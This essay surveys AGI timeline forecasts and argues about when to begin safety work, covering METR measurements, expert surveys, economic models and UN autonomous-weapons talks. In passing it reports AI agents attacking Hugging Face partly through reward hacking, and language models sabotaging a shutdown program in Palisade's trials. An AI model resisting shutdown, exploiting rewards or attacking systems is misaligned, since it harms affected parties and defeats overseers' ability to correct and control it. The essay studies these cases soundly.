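Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed many researchers about when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", which would exist once unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, half the participants named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, and half gave the probability of it arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Newspapers quote the date at which the average curve crosses 50%.

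Surveys go out of date quickly, and AI Impacts published its latest one in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find people to invite.

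The wording of the question affects forecasts even more. Respondents put the 50% date for machines doing every task at 2042, but the date for the automation of every occupation at 2098, although occupations consist of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a wider gap in the previous round, 2047 against 2116. The survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that also includes superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events. The institute asks panellists when most of them will agree that AGI exists, so they are partly forecasting one another's opinions. Such questions are easy to misreport, and the institute revised its first report after readers found an error of this kind, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

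Anyone can enter a prediction on a forecasting platform such as Metaculus and change it when news arrives. This keeps the forecasts current, but the people who choose to forecast AI there may be unusually excited about it. The platform also needs verifiable criteria. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a form of Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old Atari game. The question about the "first general AI system" adds other requirements, including assembling a model car, so a system could transform scientific research and still not qualify.

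The third method is to measure something, fit a line and extend it. This requires only two assumptions about the distant future, but both are large: that the trend will continue, and that a particular point on the line corresponds to the milestone.

### METR's task lengths

The most widely used trend line comes from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Longer tasks are usually harder for the models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

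GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are around four months. In May, for instance, the UK's AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time.

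In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. When a model completes nearly all the tasks in a set, it is hard to tell how much longer the tasks could have been. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

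A month of work (about 167 hours) is 3.4 doublings from the 16 hours models reached in March 2026. Models would get there around May 2027 if doubling takes four months, or around March 2028 if it takes seven. A working year of 2,000 hours is about seven doublings away, which at those rates means mid-2028 or spring 2030. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

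These calculations are based on tasks that models complete half the time, a success rate few employers would accept. Mythos Preview's time horizon at an 80% success rate was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much office work lacks.

### From programming speed to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to rely on METR's time horizons to predict when AI would reach the "Automated Coder" point, at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August 2026, the group acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

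Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that AI makes these programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working unaided. He thinks the gain doubles every five months and that the milestone corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so this simple version of the model gives May 2028. The top of the range in a METR study was a speed-up of only 1.2 times, though METR thought the study was biased downward. Starting from that figure makes the date just a year later. If programmers are twice as fast but the gain takes ten months to double, the date is early 2030.

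All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds encouraging. But the same few people chose the numbers for each method, and they admit they may have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

### The latest forecasts side by side

The companies' dates are partly goals. In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the company repeated that target in September 2026. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Clark and OpenAI for the claim that leading companies "expect" this between 2027 and 2028. "Expect" is too strong, because OpenAI's date is a target and Clark's estimate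 leaves about a 40% chance that it happens later or never.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 his estimate was 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention.

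The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and Kokotajlo's median comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Experts' median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065); superforecasters' median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups' medians give 80% |
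| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2042 | Science continues without major disruption; feasibility, not adoption |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 | As above |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None |
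| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Not stated until August |
| AI Futures Project (Brendan Halstead), August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | None reported |
| OpenAI, October 2025, repeated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a probability |
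| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI, loosely human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 | None reported |

### Why 2028 and 2050 can both be reasonable

Kokotajlo's 2028 and the panel's 2050 are compatible because they refer to different milestones. An AI company might prefer AI to its programmers in 2028 while AI still falls short of the best tax lawyers, editors and hospital managers, or costs ten times as much as they do. The AI Futures Project treats the Automated Coder as an early step, followed by AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

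The panel's median of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it puts the chance of arrival by 2050 at about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the overall probability reaches 50% only around 2057. These figures are rough because multiplying one panel median by another is not strictly valid. The AI Futures Project assumes that no government or company deliberately slows development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a slowdown in September, so the project's forecasts may prove too early even if its account of the technology is right.

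Some of the disagreement is still real. The panel also forecast when a model's 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours in April 2026, would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours by autumn 2027. So the experts, unlike Kokotajlo, must have expected the trend to slow considerably.

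A median also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The short forecasts depend heavily on AI helping to build better AI. The best outside evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). For the assessment, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff.

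METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR saw no clear obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

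Many people brought their forecasts forward because of the finding. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He noted that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Outsiders have little means of checking any of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR warned that its measure may exaggerate the real improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In his reply, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet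 make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Doubling the pace of research with people in charge falls short of research without people and does not automatically lead to it. Limited computing power could still hold back fully automated research, since even excellent ideas need expensive experiments.

### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that predicting text does not teach a system enough about the physical world to plan in it. On this view, language models' improving results on software tasks do not show that human-level intelligence is getting closer.

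In September, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had disputed claims that OpenAI's newest public model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI. He has long complained that these systems fail unpredictably on problems unlike those in their training data. The writer Ramez Naam made a more statistical argument the same month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*. In his reading, OpenAI's models had stopped improving on the company's real research tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a system taking over its own development.

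METR's November report is the main reply to Naam. The speed-up at Anthropic becomes clear only with models the company has not released, and thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see no lasting change of pace. Naam's scepticism is therefore understandable, and he cannot inspect most of the evidence against it.

Marcus has underestimated these systems at least once. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical questions, but mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because proofs can be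 checked, so success there does not answer Marcus's worry about messier work.

LeCun could be right that something fundamental is missing but wrong to expect a long wait. Hassabis lists continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved, yet he still says 2028 or 2029. In a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll was small and defined AGI more loosely than the Forecasting Research Institute does. It was also one of the few polls to include a direct question about superintelligence, which 6% said already existed, 21% expected in six to ten years and 13% thought might need more than 25.

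### How earlier forecasts fared

AI has a long history of premature predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists more recent failures. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026 came true. But the ledger is anonymous and collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most rash.

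Amodei was also only about a year early, at least for his own company. Pistillo and colleagues note that by November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged. That fits a rule of thumb from Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and career choice and expects things to take six to eighteen months when company leaders say six.

Todd scored forecasts from the past 18 months and found that nearly everyone else had underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters expected. The best score passed that level a year early and had reached 94% by September 2026. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until around 2054.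 In hindsight, JASON also seems to have underestimated progress when it judged in 2017 that AGI was not advancing rapidly.

In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which researchers see a 50% chance of machines doing every task has moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and now 2042. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If researchers had been using all the available evidence, they should have revised their dates in both directions, so moving them earlier each time suggests that they were reacting late. But three revisions are few, and most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT.

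Some forecasts have moved later. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, showed AI automating programming in early 2027. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and in April 2026 he moved it up to mid-2028. The scenario described the course of events its writers thought single most likely, which can come earlier than a median forecast. The AI Futures Project now estimates that the world is moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

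Todd's scores come mainly from benchmarks and company revenue. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. It is therefore clearer that people underestimated what AI can do in tests than that they underestimated how soon it would change ordinary work. The panel's definition of AGI covers nearly all economically useful non-physical tasks, so its forecast of 2050 is not as badly discredited as its members' mathematics forecasts.

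### What the spread justifies

The panel's experts set a demanding standard and expected progress to slow, but even they in effect gave AGI about a one-in-five chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). If talks began now on a treaty that takes ten years to come into force, it would do so in 2036. The Metaculus date for a general system is 2032, and the companies' dates are earlier still. Someone who trusts none of these groups in particular should still accept a substantial chance that AI will match or surpass professionals at most intellectual work within the time that laws and treaties commonly take.

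This evidence doesn't support a confident date. Forecasting superintelligence in 2028 assumes that automated programming would quickly lead to the other capabilities it requires, which nobody has observed. A confident forecast of 2050 or later assumes that progress will slow, but METR's measurements had shown no slowdown by the time the best models became too capable for its tasks to measure.

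## When to start work on long-run risks

In February 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and its cities might be crowded and polluted, but nobody could usefully work on that in 2015. Most forecasters now give much earlier dates for AGI than Ng did. This weakens his comparison but doesn't refute it, because people who start too early can spend years on the wrong problem.

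### The case for waiting

Ng gave his reasons in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had read more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know "how to productively work on that". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he made the Mars comparison again in March 2016. He later told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up a more serious problem, job losses.

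His evidence that smarter-than-human systems are far off is out of date, since language models now translate well, though they still need far more text than a person does. His doubt that researchers can do productive work on the risks yet is harder to dismiss. Even if such systems were ten years away, researchers who misjudged how those systems would work might produce nothing useful.

The Obama administration took a milder position in an October 2016 report, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes at length. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded.) The White House accepted that AGI was at least decades away. It concluded that fears of superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears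 were justified. Officials would build the skills they needed for harder problems by dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI. The White House also recommended some research on longer-term capabilities.

At about the same time, Barack Obama told *Wired* that researchers should look for benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was approaching. If it was three or five decades off, he said, a later generation would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". His plan relied on a clear warning and enough time to act on it.

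MIRI was one of the first organisations to work on these risks, and its history shows how early work can focus on the wrong kind of system. In the 2010s its researchers developed mathematical theories of ideal reasoners, such as how a perfectly consistent agent should bet on theorems it has not yet had time to prove. The systems that arrived were neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and the theories were of little use for understanding them. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research push it had begun in 2017 had made too little progress, and in 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research.

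The fullest recent case for patience is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and institutions to adopt it. Adoption is usually the slowest. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors because their owners had to rebuild the plants around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, which would leave time to notice and fix problems. In the meantime, they want governments to make society more resilient, gather better evidence, and avoid drastic measures, such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies, that would do harm if superintelligence never came.

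The argument that slow adoption protects people fits hospitals and banks better than armies or AI laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and access to the Pentagon's chatbots spread in months rather than decades. More importantly, slow adoption would not protect people from an AI system that causes harm during testing, before anyone adopts it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 mostly ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never released.

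### The case for starting early

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had disputed Oren Etzioni's survey argument in 2016, answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He wrote that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong Mars analogy. Companies were already spending heavily to build more capable AI, which he compared to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

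TIME recounts another comparison from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). In it, an alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receives an automatic out-of-office reply.

Both comparisons show why lead time matters, but they also make the work look easier to plan than it is. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's mass and path, so engineers would know roughly what they had to deflect. Researchers in 2019 didn't know when smarter-than-human AI would arrive or how it would work. So although Russell refutes the claim that a distant date is enough reason to wait, he leaves Ng's doubt about whether early work can be productive mostly unanswered.

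Yudkowsky disputed Obama's assumption that people would see the danger coming. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts with an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought no event before AGI would do this, because people would always be able to explain away the latest advance.

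He added that even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, but he supervised the first one three years later.

These examples are selective, since Herbert Simon was just as close to his field when he made his premature forecast in 1965. Still, the essay has aged fairly well. METR's task lengths give researchers a gauge that Yudkowsky lacked, but the best models now exceed the range it can measure. The break-in at Hugging Face looks a lot like a warning sign, yet some company leaders responded by calling for a slowdown and others by saying that none was needed.

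David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. Once the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. People usually cite this dilemma as a reason to act early, but Collingridge's example of the motor car also shows a risk of doing so. A British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought that the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised on untarred roads. A government that acted on that advice at once would have tackled dust and missed nearly everything else. Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse.

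### Which early work lasted

The responses that the White House received in 2016 make it possible to check Ng's doubt. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford recommended four "shovel ready" research topics, which MIRI reproduces:

- scalable oversight, or keeping a system on course when people can rarely check its work
- interruptibility, or removing a system's incentive to resist interference
- reward hacking, or preventing a system from meeting the letter of its objective in a destructive way
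- value learning, or inferring what people want without asking them directly

All four problems are still unsolved. OpenAI traced part of the Hugging Face attack to training that sometimes rewarded unintended shortcuts, an example of reward hacking, and Palisade's shutdown trials tested interruptibility. The early solutions have held up less well. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong published a proof about safe interruption in 2016, but it covered particular learning algorithms, not the language models that later sabotaged Palisade's shutdown program.

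One early solution did last. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people repeatedly choose the better of two short clips. Five years later, developers were using the same basic method to tune chatbots. The method turned language models into products millions wanted, which brought in money and probably hastened the development of the systems its inventors were worried about.

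Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, explained in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) why some work should come early and some late. The details of a distant problem are hard to foresee, so work on them is better left until the problem is closer. Other tasks benefit from an early start. A field's direction is easiest to choose while the field is small, and an early recruit can train others, who train others in turn. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so doubling the staff later cannot halve the time.

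Ord advised spending the decade to 2024 mainly on building and steering the field, and doing more direct research on specific risks after that. By his schedule, the time for direct research has arrived, and researchers can now study real systems instead of imagined ones.

### What a delay adds

In a simple model, the risk of waiting depends on when smarter-than-human systems are likely to arrive. Let F(t) be the probability that they arrive within t years, L the number of years the work takes, and w the number of years people wait before starting. The probability that the systems arrive before the work is done is F(L) if people start now and F(w + L) if they wait. Waiting therefore raises the chance of finishing too late by F(w + L) − F(L).

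For example, suppose the work takes five years, people are considering waiting five years to start, and F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the median arrival time in years. This formula gives the same chance of arrival every year, about 3% if the median is 24 years and 11% if it is six. These figures are invented, though the two longer medians in the table are close to the dates forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and by Metaculus for AGI.

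| Median arrival | Too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in five years | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 13% | 25% | 12 points |
| 6 years | 44% | 69% | 25 points |
| 1 year | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

With these lead times, the risk added by delay grows as the forecast gets shorter, peaks at 25 points when the median is five years, and then falls. If the systems are likely to arrive next year, a five-year project will almost certainly be late even if it starts now, and people would do better to look for one that takes six months.

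### When waiting wins

In the model so far, early work takes nothing away from other projects and is certain to be useful. To drop those assumptions, suppose that the finished work is worth 100 units if it is ready in time and nothing otherwise. Starting now instead of in five years gives up 8 units of good that the money and staff would have done elsewhere. The early work also has only some chance of fitting the systems that eventually arrive. If it doesn't fit, people discover this after five years and start again from the same point as if they had waited.

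The gain from starting now is the chance of a fit, times the risk that waiting adds, times 100. If the chance of a fit is 50%, the gain is about 6 units for a median forecast of 24 years and 12 for a median of six years. Starting now uses 8 units, so waiting is better under the distant forecast and starting now is better under the near one. Starting now is worthwhile only if the chance of a fit exceeds about 69% under the distant forecast, or about a third under the near one.

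The cost of starting early matters as much as the date. If an early start cost only 1 unit, a 9% chance of a fit would justify it even with a median of 24 years. The White House was therefore sensible, on its own assumptions, to recommend some long-term research. Someone who accepts Ng's doubts can also support a few cheap projects while opposing an expensive programme.

Waiting looks better when people can make only one serious attempt. They then have to weigh the chance of being late against the chance of aiming better. Under the same formula, with the 24-year median, a five-year wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a fit from 50% to more than 58%, which five years of progress in AI could easily do. With the six-year median, the chance would have to rise above 89%. A one-year wait with that median would need to raise it only above 56%, so a short delay to learn something specific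 can be reasonable even when time is short.

The model leaves out several factors. Late work may still be worth something, and the arrival of smarter-than-human systems is not itself a catastrophe. Lead times range from months for a reporting rule to more than a decade for a treaty. Safety research can also bring the arrival date forward, as the backflip experiment suggests.

### What economists' models add

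Economists have published more careful models, but these mostly cover how fast to use AI or how much to spend on safety, rather than when to start safety work.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's 2023 working paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, models how quickly society should adopt a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous. A sector that has adopted it may be unable to go back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. Companies move too quickly because they don't bear all the damage they might cause. Surprisingly, if the damage would be large and would grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because a disaster would do more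 damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model suggests that militaries should use AI for payroll first and targeting last. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy pushed AI into battlefield management and office work at the same time. Defenders of the strategy would point out that the model doesn't include an adversary. A defense ministry that adopts AI more slowly than a rival may face a danger the model leaves out.

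In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies commonly value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk in most cases, even if people place no value on future generations. For the United States, that would be around $300 billion a year.

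The weak point in Jones's argument is the assumed amount of risk that each dollar removes, which nobody has measured. If research involves as many steps that must be done in sequence as Ord supposed, a government that started late could not catch up by spending more. This favors modest spending early, but it also casts doubt on whether anyone could use $300 billion well next year.

Bostrom has moved some way from the position people usually associate with him. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if all that matters is the welfare of people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone eventually dies of ageing or disease, which superintelligence might cure. If people could expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch, launching would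 raise their life expectancy even at a 97% risk of killing everyone.

In this model, people die during any delay, but waiting can still be the better choice. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the world's population. As a rough illustration, suppose that a launch today had a 20% risk of killing everyone and would otherwise end those deaths. A year's delay would save more of the people now alive if it cut the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. It might well do that if the year were spent on productive safety research, but not if it were spent idle. In many of Bostrom's cases, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully using it. Such a pause is most useful to people who already know what they want to test, so his case for building AI quickly is compatible with starting safety work early.

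The 97% figure depends on the enormous lifespan, and Bostrom deliberately excludes future generations. Anyone who counts them will want much more caution, because extinction would also prevent their lives, while a delay of a few years would do them very little harm.

### The autonomous-weapons talks

The United Nations' talks on autonomous weapons are about the closest the world has come to testing an early start. When experts first met in Geneva in May 2014, hardly any such weapons were in use. States later set up a formal group of governmental experts, which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

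The blinding-laser protocol is the best precedent for acting before a weapon spreads. States adopted it in October 1995, when no army had used such lasers widely, and it took effect less than three years later. But negotiators could describe the weapon in a sentence, and most armies could do without it. Autonomy, by contrast, is a feature of many weapons, and Ukraine's troops rely on it whenever jamming cuts the link to a drone.

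The convention's latest review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on one, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The group of experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes this as the opening of formal negotiations, but some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained that "develop"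 replaced it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are accurate. The experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, which they could hardly have done without years of argument over definitions. Yet twelve years after the first meeting, no specific international rule binds anyone who builds or uses these weapons, although the general laws of war still apply.

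An early start did not help much because the main obstacle was the convention's consensus rule, which lets any one country block an agreement. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the arms producers whose opposition weakened this agreement. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Willing governments can move quickly, although Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that "diplomats are very slow." In October 1996, Canada invited states to ban anti-personnel mines, and 122 signed a treaty fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they fear Russia.

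A later start would probably not have produced a stronger result. Supporters of waiting could say that the diplomats of 2014 were arguing about machines they had not seen. This is partly true, and "human control" is still hard to define. But in 2014 governments would have been giving up weapons they did not yet have, while by 2026 they were being asked to limit weapons that were hitting targets every day in Ukraine. This is what Collingridge's dilemma predicts, and it is the clearest evidence in this case for acting early.

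If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, and enough countries ratify it within two years, the whole process will have taken sixteen years. Suppose work on an agreement on smarter-than-human systems started today and took as long. In the delay model, the probability that the agreement would come too late is 37% if the median forecast for the arrival of such systems is 24 years from now, and 84% if it is six. Governments that take the shorter forecasts seriously can't rely on a consensus treaty as their main protection.

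Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, suggest that fear might speed up government action. They argue that governments tend to control a technology once they perceive an extreme risk, as with nuclear weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, they see fear as a useful warning when it makes people anticipate harm. But fear can get governments to sign a treaty quickly without ensuring that they keep to it. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention, which had no system of inspection.

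### The 2026 calls to slow development

Slowing AI down also gains lead time. If the work takes five years, lengthening the median arrival time from six years to eight lowers the chance of finishing the work too late from 44% to 35%.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown in AI development. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed that the whole industry needed to slow down.

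Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, responded for the military. He considered winning the AI race one of the country's most important tasks, for military and economic reasons, and said the United States must not lose it, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, which cited Politico. President Trump took a similar view and dismissed the fears, saying that people would keep advanced AI under control. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a runaway AI could break into Pentagon systems as easily as any others. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries asked Congress to immediately pass a law requiring new reviews and putting human judgement at the centre of autonomous systems' decisions.

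Meink's objection is the hardest for supporters of a slowdown to answer. If one country slows and the other doesn't, smarter-than-human systems may arrive at almost the same time, and the less careful developer may build them first. Kritski and Almeida reject the idea of a race with a finishing line, but they note that Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. Meink's reasoning has a gap, though, because being first helps a country only if it can control what it has built, and OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to realise that its own agents were responsible.

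The companies' motives also deserve some suspicion, because a coordinated slowdown would tend to protect the firms already ahead. Placing evaluators inside companies is the most useful of Amodei's proposals in the short run, because it needs no agreement between rivals and would give outsiders evidence about claims they now have to take on trust.

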